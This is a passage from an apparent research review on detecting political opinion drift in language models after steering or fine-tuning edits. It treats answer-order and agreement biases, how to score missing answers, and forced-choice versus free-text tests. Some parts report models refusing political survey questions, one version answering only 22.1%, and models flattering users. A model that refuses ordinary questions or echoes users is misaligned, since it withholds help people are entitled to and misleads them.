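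Across 1,056 combinations, the overlap between two directions correlated with the spillover at 0.59 when the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat and at 0.74 when the prompt specified a conservative Republican. Squaring these correlations suggests that overlap accounts for about 35% and 55% of the variation in spillover, respectively, which makes it useful for prediction but leaves much unexplained.

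The personas also changed the overlaps. Without a persona, the liberal–conservative direction had almost no overlap with directions such as good–bad and strong–weak. "Liberal" overlapped with "good" at 0.39 under the liberal persona, and "conservative" overlapped with "good" at 0.47 under the conservative persona. Kozlowski and colleagues predicted spillover better when they measured the overlap under the persona the model was using.

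These results could be relevant to the agreeable model, because the kind–cruel direction stays close to good–bad under either persona. An edit for kindness might therefore have little political effect by default, but push the model left when it speaks as a liberal and right when it speaks as a conservative. This prediction is not yet reliable, because the experiment measured word associations, and linking "soft" with "good" does not imply a position on prisons.

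*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), by Kozlowski and Boutyline, reports the same relation between overlap and spillover without personas. The spillover was much smaller in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than in one with 3 billion, but so was the effect on the target. Steering seemed to have less effect on the larger model in general, so larger models may not separate concepts more cleanly. A developer who increased the steering strength to make the edit work would presumably increase the side effects too.

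Overlap could also explain why the same hallucination edit moved Gemma left and Llama right, if the relevant directions overlap differently in the two models. Siu and colleagues suggest that a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so that unrelated concepts have to share space. They offer this only as a hypothesis because their experiments did not isolate the shared components. Zhang and colleagues' general political neurons suggest a related kind of sharing between political topics.

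### When a political shift follows from the new value

If a model's answers about taxes shift after an edit for truthfulness, the shift is fairly clearly drift. The same shift after an edit for compassion might not be, because a model that gives more weight to suffering has a reason to favour help for poor people, and a developer who wanted a more compassionate model could have expected that.

A sensible test is whether the new value is a reason for the new answer, apart from party politics. Respect for authority is a reason to favour obedience in schools. People who favour obedience in schools often also oppose higher taxes on the rich, but respect for authority is not much of a reason to oppose them. If editing a model's respect for authority changes both answers, the change on schools probably follows from the value, while the change on taxes suggests that the model has picked up a whole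 political outlook.

Many cases will be harder to settle. Compassionate people can disagree about raising taxes on the rich, because some believe that low taxes create jobs for the poor. The policies they support depend on what they think those policies do, as well as on their compassion. If an edit changes those beliefs too, it has done more than make the model compassionate.

Political Compass coordinates can't separate these cases, so a researcher needs the individual items. When sorting them in advance, it would help to note whether the new value should raise each answer, lower it or leave it unchanged. Yu and colleagues made such predictions for their values questionnaire, so they could tell that the political question mostly hadn't moved as expected.

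Human data can suggest how large a related change ought to be. In the Norwegian sample, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.67, and their standard deviations are 4.6 and 4.5. People who score 5.7 points higher on loyalty would therefore score, on average, about

0.67 × (4.5/4.6) × 5.7 = 3.7

points higher on authority. Gemma 4's authority score rose by 8.4, more than twice as much. Care correlates with loyalty at 0.37, so on the same reasoning it should have risen by about 2 points, but it fell by nearly 8. Human correlations are only a rough guide here, but a fall in care on this scale is hard to regard as part of becoming more loyal.

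Running the edit in reverse and at several strengths can also help show whether a political shift follows from the edited value. If it does, strengthening the value should increase the shift and weakening it should reverse it. Gemma 4's loyalty score did not fall under betrayal steering, which suggests that something else was happening. Even a positive result would not be enough on its own, because two values with overlapping directions would also rise and fall together even if neither gave a reason for the other.

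A shift in political answers can break a promise of neutrality even when it follows from the edited value. If a model edited to be more compassionate starts arguing for higher welfare spending, users will notice, whatever the reason. The developer should therefore include survey items that shift this way in the signed lean score, even if it doesn't count them as drift.

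## Can an edit change how a model fills in the form but not its views?

An edit can change a model's response style, meaning its habits of answering regardless of a question's content, and the survey results will then look like a change of opinion. A model that picks the first option more often than before will seem to have moved towards whichever opinions the pollster listed first. If it agrees with statements more often, it will seem to have moved towards whatever most of them assert. A model that starts declining political questions may also seem to have moved, depending on how the researcher scores the missing answers.

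Researchers can catch many of these false alarms by varying the form of the questions. If a model takes the same side of an issue after they swap the order of the answer options or reverse the statement, it is reasonable to call that a view. This check matters more for agreeableness edits than for most others, because they train something close to saying yes.

### The pull of the letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how strongly their 43 models favoured the letter A, whatever it stood for. Across their different option orders, every answer appeared equally often beside every letter, so a model that responded only to content would pick each letter equally often. For a question with k options,

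A-bias = P(model picks A) − 1/k

Every model had a substantial bias toward the answer labeled "A". The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not reduce it. On the question about a person's sex, just swapping the order of "male" and "female" changed which sex GPT-2 seemed to over-represent. Averaging over answer orders removed most of the differences between models, although instruction-tuned models still varied more from one question to the next than base models, which had no training as assistants.

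People have such habits too, and in written surveys they tend to favour options near the top of the list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for this and four other human habits, using 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions. No model showed the human pattern on all five. Typing errors, which people ignore, changed the models' answers, so a pollster's experience with people is a poor guide to which details will affect a model's answers.

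Their comparison of Llama 2 models before and after preference training is more directly relevant to edits. The trained versions reacted less to wording that sways people, but usually more to typing errors. Where an error significantly changed both versions' answers, the trained version changed more in 23 of 29 cases. Preference training apparently changed how the models responded to the form of a question.

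Newer models are generally less affected by answer position, at least on questions of fact. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to every question in a knowledge test under A, then under B, and so on. When models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the first two gaps to 5.1 and 1.5 points and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. In Chinese, however, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step thinking. These results may understate the problem for opinions, because position could override a weak preference between two policies more easily than knowledge of a fact.

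*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also found mostly small effects in recent models. In 82.7% of model-item pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 33 attempts, even though 12 of those attempts reversed the options. The main exception was GPT-5 mini, which moved up to 23.3 points towards the last option in a yes/no format, but 15.8 points towards the first when it restated its answer openly. A correction measured in one format may therefore be wrong for another.

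### When subtraction fails

Suppose a model would choose "favour" 60% of the time if the form had no influence, and that a pull towards A adds 10 points to whichever option is labelled A. When "favour" is option A, the model chooses it 70% of the time. Subtracting the score before the edit from the score after it would remove this pull if it stayed the same. But if the edit increases the pull to 25 points, the model chooses "favour" 85% of the time, and the battery shows 15 points of drift.

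Asking the question in both orders solves this. When "favour" is option B, the model chooses it 50% of the time before the edit and 35% afterwards. The average across the two orders is 60% both before and after the edit.

Some edits leave the way a model fills in the form roughly unchanged. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale, average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale's length, both in versions of a model fine-tuned to represent different groups and in the base model prompted with descriptions of those groups. They attribute the shift to the base model, which is small (3.5 billion parameters), and not to the fine-tuning. Comparing answers from before and after an edit would remove most of a bias like that.

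Activation steering can give a model a new bias towards particular answer letters. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They then changed what the letters stood for and kept the steering the same. If the steering had captured the idea of "expected", it should have favoured that answer under any letter.

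Steering mostly favoured the answer's original letter rather than its meaning. Under the original lettering, it raised the log-probability of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63. When the researchers reassigned the letters so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the shift towards the original letter was still 3.00, while the shift towards the intended meaning was −0.33. The effect carried over to other labels, such as Z or 3 in place of C, and followed the label when the researchers moved it to another row.

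On a set of everyday moral judgements, however, steering followed the meaning of the answer more than its letter, and in one of the four models it also did so on a test of logical inference. A direction built from free-text replies, as an agreeableness direction might be, is also less likely to contain a preference for letters. But a developer who builds a direction from multiple-choice questions and tests it with a multiple-choice battery could easily mistake a preference for answering C for a change in political views.

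Steering can still favour one answer letter even when the letters are balanced while building the direction. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built directions for 40 datasets, putting the desired answer at A half the time and at B the other half. On some datasets steering worked better when the desired answer was at A, and on others when it was at B. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", it generally worked better towards "Yes". A battery that uses only one answer order can therefore exaggerate or understate an edit's effect.

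The usual remedy is to ask each question with its answer options in every order, or in just the original and reversed orders if the options form a scale. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, describes reordering as the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's interface. Removing the option letters lowers accuracy, and telling a model that the options are in random order does not eliminate the bias.

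Reordering the options does not remove every effect of their position. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the middle option at C, so a growing preference for C would still look like a move to the middle. A very strong preference for one letter can also look like a change of opinion. Suppose a model chooses "favour" 90% of the time in either order, and an edit damages it so that it always picks A. It now chooses "favour" 100% of the time in one order and never in the other, which averages to 50%. Measured support falls by 40 points, but only because the model has stopped responding to the question. Researchers should therefore report the gap between the orders as well as the average. If the gap has grown a lot, the item is no longer good evidence about opinion.

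### A change in the readiness to agree

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Language models share no such tendency. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the 2025 paper's tests found a lean towards "No" in English, and other work shows that some models strongly favour "Yes" and others "No".

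An edit can change this tendency sharply. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each prompt asked the model to respond as a friend, stated the user's opinion and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan tested both sides of 25 topics. For example, one user preferred cats to dogs and another preferred dogs to cats.

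On matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, steering reduced agreement by 92% on one set of opinions and by 75% on their opposites. A researcher who asked only about cats would have concluded that the model now preferred dogs. Agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. The steering direction was the average difference between activations when the model disagreed and when it agreed, so it captured general disagreement as well as resistance to flattery.

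The effect was largest on topics where the model had agreed with both sides. Agreement on those topics fell by 88.9% on average, compared with 14.3% for correct statements that had started with about the same level of agreement. Buchan could predict the size of the fall from the lower of the two agreement rates before steering, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. A developer could use the same check before an edit. If a model agrees both that immigration should rise and that it should fall, an edit that changes how readily it agrees is likely to have an especially large effect on its answers about immigration.

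### Why a battery needs statements from both sides

A change in agreement can produce an apparent political shift if a battery has more statements from one side than the other. Suppose "agree" is the left-leaning answer on 20 of 30 items and the right-leaning answer on the other 10. Before the edit, the model agrees with the left-leaning statements 70% of the time and with the right-leaning ones 30% of the time. Since disagreeing with a right-leaning statement counts as a left-leaning answer, its share of left-leaning answers is

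(20 × 70% + 10 × 70%) / 30 = 70%

The edit then lowers agreement by 20 points on every item, to 50% and 10%. The share becomes

(20 × 50% + 10 × 90%) / 30 = 63.3%

The model seems to have moved right by nearly 7 points, although it still prefers the left-leaning statements by the same 40 points. With 15 items of each kind, the share would have stayed at 70%. In general, if L items have a left-leaning "agree" and R items a right-leaning one, then

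change in left share = change in agreement × (L − R)/(L + R)

The Political Compass Test is unbalanced in the other direction. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) coded the test's propositions by hand and counted 36 as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning. A model that mildly agreed with everything would therefore score to the right. If those 56 items counted equally, a 10-point rise in agreement would lower the share of left-leaning answers by about 2.9 points, so a model could look more conservative only because it agreed more often.

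On moral questionnaires like the MFQ, endorsing an item raises the score for its foundation. A model that had become more likely to endorse statements could therefore score higher on loyalty, authority and purity at once, even if its moral views had not changed. Comparing each foundation's score with the model's average across all foundations would remove a uniform rise, but it would also hide a real increase in every kind of moral concern.

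A researcher who can't add items to an unbalanced political battery can score left-leaning and right-leaning statements separately and give the two scores equal weight, as *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) does. In the 30-item example, left-leaning answers fall from 70% to 50% on one group of statements and rise from 70% to 90% on the other, so the average stays at 70%. The 10 right-leaning items then have as much influence as the 20 left-leaning ones, which makes the result noisier.

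Balancing protects a signed lean score but not item movement. In the example, every answer moved by 20 points, however many items of each kind there were. To separate a change of view from a change in agreement, a researcher can use the method in Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. With f as the percentage agreement with left-leaning statements and r as the percentage agreement with right-leaning ones, their formulas become

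view = 50 + (f − r)/2  agreement habit = (f + r)/2 − 50

Before the edit, f is 70 and r is 30, so the view is 70 and the agreement habit is 0. After the edit, f is 50 and r is 10. The view is still 70, but the habit has fallen to −20, which accounts for the whole change in f and r.

Meyer and colleagues had good reason to make this separation. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some statements indicate a trait and others indicate its opposite. People who agree with one kind tend to reject the other, and in a sample of 20,993 people the correlations between the two ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Across the models, they were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so a model that gave high ratings to statements about being worried also tended to give high ratings to statements about staying calm.

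By their calculation, response habits explained between 81% and 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Some models favoured the high end of the scale and others the low end. The companies' own closed models, the most capable in the sample, were affected less, but they were still affected. Two versions of one model have far more in common than two models from different companies, so these percentages do not apply directly to comparisons of a model before and after an edit. They do mean that the trait the edit targets needs the same check as the opinions. If an edited model endorses both "I sympathise with other people's feelings" and a statement of indifference to them, it has learned to agree with statements regardless of their content rather than to be more agreeable.

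The formulas assume that a change in agreement affects both sides equally, but often it won't. A model that already agrees 95% of the time has almost no room to agree more. Buchan's results were uneven even for interchangeable tastes. If agreement started at 93% on both sides, relative falls of 92% on one side and 75% on the other would leave it at about 7% and 23%, and the 16-point difference would look like a new preference.

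Opposed political statements are also rarely exact opposites. Someone can think that immigration strengthens a country and still want less of it, so agreeing with both may be a considered position. A few pairs of opposed statements about cats and dogs would help show whether the model's general tendency to agree had changed. But they can't exactly correct the political results, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response habits were less consistent between different kinds of test than within one.

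### When the model stops answering

An edit can also change how often a model answers at all. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained two models that differed only in the written principles used to judge their replies. Anthropic chose one set, and the other came from 1,002 American adults who proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot. The pretraining data, training steps and random seeds were the same, so the comparison is unusually clean.

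On OpinionQA, the model trained on the public's principles scored 2 to 3 points lower for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. It had not moved closer to one side than the other. Huang and colleagues believe it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of principles about impartiality. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that consulting the American public had made the model's opinions less like those of Americans.

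The same model was more willing to answer some other controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. A general refusal test could therefore have missed its reluctance to answer political questions, so researchers need to record non-response on the opinion survey itself.

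The share of survey questions a model answers can change greatly between versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on OpinionQA. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June. For example, the March version predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. At most about 333 of the 1,506 questions could therefore have an answer from both versions of GPT-4.

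The March and June versions of GPT-3.5 both answered nearly every question, but 27% of the answers differed between them. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of the answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance does not explain the difference. But these figures don't show whether the model's opinions or its response style changed, and OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed.

Steering can cause non-response just by disrupting the format of a reply. *Representation Without Control* (2026) asked a model for exactly two whole numbers. At one steering strength, 106 of 216 replies to one group of prompts broke that rule, compared with 46 of 216 replies to a second group of prompts, which came from a different model. Non-response can also fall, as it may have in Terry's sports-team models.

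### How to score a missing answer

Suppose a model answers all 100 items in a survey before an edit, and 60 of its answers are left-leaning. After the edit it answers only 80 items, and 48 of those answers are left-leaning. Whether its lean appears to have changed depends on how the researcher treats the 20 unanswered items.

| Treatment of the 20 missing answers | Left-leaning share after the edit | Apparent change |
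|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 60% | None |
| Count each as half left, half right | 58% | 2 points right |
| Count all as right-leaning | 48% | 12 points right |
| Count all as left-leaning | 68% | 8 points left |

Leaving out unanswered items is common, and it is reasonable for a score that describes only the answers given. But the answered items may no longer be representative of the whole survey. Suppose half the items concern the economy, where 80% of the model's answers lean left, and half concern crime, where 40% do, so the overall left-leaning share is 60%. If the edited model still answers every economic item but only a fifth of the crime items, that share rises to about 73% with no change of view on either topic.

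Counting missing answers as neutral causes a different error. It moves any model that declines more often towards the centre, and it can hide a growing lean in the answers that remain. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this problem in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some of its questions give too little information, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. The score for these questions is

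score = share of questions answered × lean of the answers

Here an answer means naming one of the groups, and the lean runs from −1 (against the stereotype) to +1 (in line with it). Steering a Qwen model against stereotypes lowered the score in all 11 categories. On religion, the score fell slightly, from 0.075 to 0.072, but only because the share of questions the model answered fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing each score by the share answered shows that the lean rose from 0.09 to 0.15, so the answers it did give were more stereotyped.

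This did not happen in every model. In a Llama model, the share of questions answered barely changed, and on questions with enough information, the lean fell in all six categories tested. Knowing the steering method is therefore not enough to predict its effect on non-response.

Li and colleagues corrected for changes in which questions a model answers by giving each type of question the same weight it had among the answers before steering. This removed more than half of an apparent worsening in the model's preferences. In the battery on the economy and crime, giving each topic half the weight brings the share back from 73% to 60%. The method can't correct for this if the model has stopped answering questions on a topic, or if it now answers only the milder questions about crime.

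Another approach is to retry unanswered prompts. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) retried them up to five times and left out only those that failed all six attempts. This recovers answers but can hide the edit's effect. A model that declines 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, would still answer about 74% of prompts within six attempts. *Framing the Narrative* avoids this problem by reporting refusal rates from the first attempt.

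Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and also counted any reply shorter than 50 characters. The length rule may suit free-text answers, but it would count every valid single-letter answer to a poll as a refusal. A broader definition can include replies that discuss a question without taking a side, which makes refusals harder to distinguish from answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used such a definition and had two language models classify the replies. Their classifications correlated at 0.74 with a person's on a sample of 700.

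The same audit sensibly reports refusals as a separate result and leaves them out of the main political score. It then repeats the analysis twice, first giving every refusal the same fixed score, then scoring each refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the finding. If the finding holds in the second repeat, the missing answers cannot have produced it.

For drift, this means reporting the non-response rate before and after the edit, the change on items that both versions answered, and the range of possible results for the rest. In the 100-item example, that range is 48% to 68%, so the survey can't show whether the model's opinions moved, or in which direction. For GPT-4 in June 2023, the range would have been about 78 percentage points wide.

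## Do forced-choice answers match what the model says in free text?

Even if the agreeable model answers every item, and its answers stay consistent when the researcher reverses the options and the statements, it has only picked from a list. Its users will mostly read paragraphs, so the developer needs to know whether a shift in its survey answers predicts a shift in its free text. The evidence so far suggests that the two usually move in the same direction, but that the size of one shift poorly predicts the size of the other.

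### When nothing forces a choice

In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave the 62 Political Compass propositions to ten chat models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. They listed the four answer options but did not require the models to choose one. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. A version of Mistral had the highest rate of valid answers, at 75.8%.

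The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. Yet it gave arguments for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused outright in only 6. Most of the answers the test counts as invalid were therefore ordinary prose of the kind that users read.

Ten of the 12 earlier papers that used the test had added an instruction to make models choose. Röttger and colleagues tried four increasingly forceful versions. The first told the model to answer only with the label. The second added that it had to pick one of the four options, the third added that the user would otherwise lose their job, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 still gave almost none. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped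 answering when the instructions included threats.

Small changes in wording also affected the answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition moved its coordinates from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. Across ten paraphrases of the opening question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. Even if a researcher uses the same wording before and after an edit, the shift they measure may be specific to that wording.

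Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a post for a personal blog, though they still told the model to take a clear stance. GPT-4 labelled the responses, matching human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when given options but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same with 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic propositions were from left to right, so both models looked less left-wing in free text.

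Neither model disagreed with a proposition on the form and then agreed with it in free text. This suggests that much of the gap arose because the models generally agreed more readily on the form, and less of it because they reversed their opinions on individual issues. An edit that changes how readily a model agrees could therefore also change the gap.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that match how people are likely to use them, checking extensively how wording affects the answers, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Even in free text, Mistral contradicted itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13 when the writing task changed.

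### The first letter and the written answer

Some mismatches arise because researchers often read only the probabilities of the option letters at the start of a reply. A chat model may be more likely to start with "Sure" or "As an AI", so those probabilities are for a reply it would seldom give.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six models, ten times each with the options shuffled, and compared the most probable first letter with the choice in the full written reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time in the largest. Refusals explained a good part of the mismatch, but much of it remained when they were excluded.

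An example in the prompt could skew the model's first letter. When the researchers showed the largest Llama 2 model a dummy question with the answer "C", its most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when they only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, shuffling the options also changed the written choice less than the first letter. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, and warns against relying on the first token alone.

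These were models from 2023 and early 2024, and their written answers were still choices from a list. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, used a different order with newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The model first wrote a free-text answer to a Political Compass proposition, and the researchers then read the probabilities of the option letters. When the text stated a clear position, the most probable option matched it 95.0% of the time, but only 75.3% of the time for the smallest Gemma model.

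Writing before choosing an option may change the answer, however. Models scored an average of 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian with the ordinary chat procedure than with a direct choice, though these differences could have been chance. With reasoning switched on, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the procedures, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain. A developer who switches procedures between the two runs could mistake the resulting difference for drift.

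### Agreement in newer models

*Framing the Narrative*, from September 2026, compared models' answers on a five-point form with their free-text answers of up to 50 words on ten political topics. Three language models scored each free-text answer on the same five-point scale, and the researchers took the median. Across seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B, the form and free-text scores correlated at 0.58. The two scores fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of matched cases.

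A correlation of 0.58 means that one format accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The share of answers on the same side is also not much higher than in 2024, when GPT-3.5 and Mistral reversed their answers on roughly a third of propositions, though the questions and scoring differ too much for a close comparison. The mismatch evidently persists in newer models.

### The case for forced choice

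One argument for forced choice is that different questionnaires give similar results. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models, ten times each. Most tests placed most models left of centre. On the Political Compass, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. The main exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most models as centrist.

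This makes it unlikely that the leaning comes from peculiar questions in one online quiz. But all the tests offered a fixed set of answers, and Rozado's prompts pressed the models to choose one. Any distortion from this format would affect all 11 tests, so their agreement does not show that the models' essays lean the same way.

Forced choice can also remove the need for a judge that may itself be biased, though not in every study. The models Rozado tested sometimes replied at length, so the study used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to an option. In a sample of 119 replies, GPT-3.5's choices agreed with Rozado's own 93% of the time.

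Forced-choice questions also take so little computation that researchers can repeat them on a scale rarely possible with free text. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) collected more than 260 million answers to the Political Compass from models playing 200,000 different characters, and judged that free text would have been computationally impractical. Repeated answers can also be fairly steady. In Rozado's study, a chat model's score typically varied by about 7% of its average across ten attempts at the same test.

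### Can a wrong reading still track change?

A form can measure drift correctly even if its absolute reading is wrong, as long as the error stays the same. Here the error is the gap between the form and free text, so for any item,

change on the form = change in free text + change in the gap between them

Suppose the agreeable model favours nuclear power 62% of the time on the form and 50% of the time in free text. If the edit lowers both figures by 14 points, the gap stays at 12 points and the form measures the change correctly. If the edit lowers only the form's figure, the developer sees 14 points of drift that no reader would notice. If it lowers only the free-text figure, users see a change that the form doesn't show.

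Forced-choice answers therefore need to be stable over repeated runs, and they and free-text answers also need to change together when the model is edited. The correlation of 0.58 doesn't show whether they do, because it compares positions rather than changes in position. The two formats could agree on most of a hundred items before and after an edit, yet disagree about which five had changed.

*Framing the Narrative* partly tests this by measuring how far forced-choice and free-text answers moved when the researchers slanted the question. They changed the prompts, not the models, so this is only a stand-in for an edit. One treatment swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The other built in a partisan assumption, such as that immigration depresses wages. Every model's answers moved towards the slant of the question in both formats.

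The effects differed considerably in size between the form and free text. Swapping terms moved answers by an average of more than 0.9 points on the form and less than 0.6 in free text. Partisan assumptions had a larger effect in free text than on the form in eight of the ten models. They moved Command A's answers by only 0.37 points on the form, which could have been chance once the researchers allowed for related topics, but by more than a point in free text. Part of this difference comes from the tasks, since a question about how immigration depresses wages practically requires a one-sided answer, whereas on the form the model could say whether it agreed that immigration depresses wages.

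Graham and colleagues' experiments with actual edits also fit this pattern. The edits produced small shifts on OpinionQA and larger ones in free text, mostly in the same direction. So the argument that a stable form can track change holds up reasonably well for direction but not for size, and a form that shows no change gives little assurance that free text hasn't changed.

### Does a compass position predict practical behaviour?

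*Navigating the digital spectrum* also tested whether political positions carry over to practical work. It first measured how stable the positions were across 300 combinations of language, wording, option order and other settings for each model and condition. Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The smallest Gemma model's answers leaned left or right no more consistently than chance, so its position near the centre was not evidence of centrist views. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the answers on economic items leaned left.

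They then assigned political personas by prompt, again as a stand-in for an edit. The personas changed the compass scores a lot. Gemma 3 12B started at −2.73 on the economic axis and averaged +6.94 under a free-market persona and −7.42 under a Marxist one.

The same kinds of persona had much less effect on hate-speech detection. The models judged 13,320 examples directed at ten groups, such as women, Muslims and white people. The choice of persona and its wording each accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the average probability of answering "hate", on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy varied with the group targeted. Without a persona, the models ranked a hateful example above a harmless one an average of 69% of the time for examples directed at LGBT+ people and 57% for those directed at women, compared with 50% for guessing.

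In a second task, the models had to identify whether the sentiment towards each of 30 debate topics was positive or negative. Left-wing personas lowered accuracy by 9.9 percentage points on average and right-wing ones by 11.1, while a centrist persona lowered it by only 2.6. The left-wing and right-wing personas made mistakes on different topics.

The researchers have not yet calculated the correlation between compass positions and hate-speech performance, so their results don't rule out a connection. The results show that a very large move on the compass can accompany a modest change in performance on a practical task. However, both tasks have right answers, which may limit how much a model's behaviour changes. An essay on nuclear power has no right answer, so a change in opinion could affect it more.

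### Measuring free text directly

A developer can test the model's writing directly instead of predicting it from forced-choice answers. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real conversations between people and chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 writing requests, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling and phrasing. They then combined each request with a neutral, positive and negative version of each issue, which gave about 2.49 million prompts.

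Llama 3.1 70B rates each reply on a five-point scale from wholly favourable to wholly unfavourable, or labels it a refusal. With neutral prompts, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half its replies on 180 of the 212 issues. For example, it wrote favourably about reducing carbon emissions and neutrally about the ethics of abortion. Comparing these labels before and after an edit would measure opinion drift in conditions close to ordinary use.

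Llama's labels scored 0.77 against 500 human-labelled replies, on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights each category equally. Llama mostly erred by confusing "only" with "mostly", and merging those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook support for opposition, so its labels are better evidence that an opinion changed sides than that it became stronger or weaker.

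The full procedure also takes a lot of work. Even with a reduced set of 1,000 writing requests, the neutral prompts alone produce 1.06 million replies per model, at five per prompt. A developer could instead use 20 issues and 50 requests, with one reply per prompt, for 1,000 replies before the edit and 1,000 after.

The evaluation that OpenAI published in October 2025 is smaller, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. GPT-5 grades the replies for five faults:

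- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing without good reason

The second fault is especially relevant to the agreeable model, which might echo an angry user without changing its answer to any poll question. But the overall score, from 0 to 1, measures only the amount of bias, so it could miss a switch from one side to the other. Even OpenAI's own example answers, written to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero, so differences between versions are easier to interpret than a single version's score.

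Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from the left and one from the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helped equally with both. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. This is a good test of whether a model treats both sides fairly, but it could miss opinion drift, because an edited model could change its position on nuclear power and still write equally good essays for and against it.

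Using another model as the grader gave similar results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of individual judgements about even-handedness, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. However, two graders who share a leaning can agree and both be wrong. Graders can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes accepted a reply that sounded neutral but avoided the request, while Claude marked it down.

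Judges may also be less reliable on closed models, which are the ones most people use. In *Framing the Narrative*, pairs of judges put the open-weight models' answers in the same category (for, against or neutral) at least 70% of the time. For the three closed models, which included GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, they agreed 40% to 58% of the time. The researchers checked the judges against people only on open-weight answers, where judges and people chose the same side 80.5% of the time.

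An agreeableness edit could also change a judge's errors, because the judge might mislabel a warmer tone as support for whatever the user is asking about. The developer can check this by having people label some replies from the original and edited models without knowing which model wrote each one.

### What a shift on the form licenses

Suppose the agreeable model's probability of choosing "favour" on nuclear power falls from 62% to 48% after the edit. The developer can report that the edit made the model less likely to choose "favour" when given that wording and those options. If the fall persists across paraphrases and option orders, the developer also has good reason to expect that the model's writing has moved in the same direction, but the result doesn't justify telling users that its essays have become 14 points less favourable.

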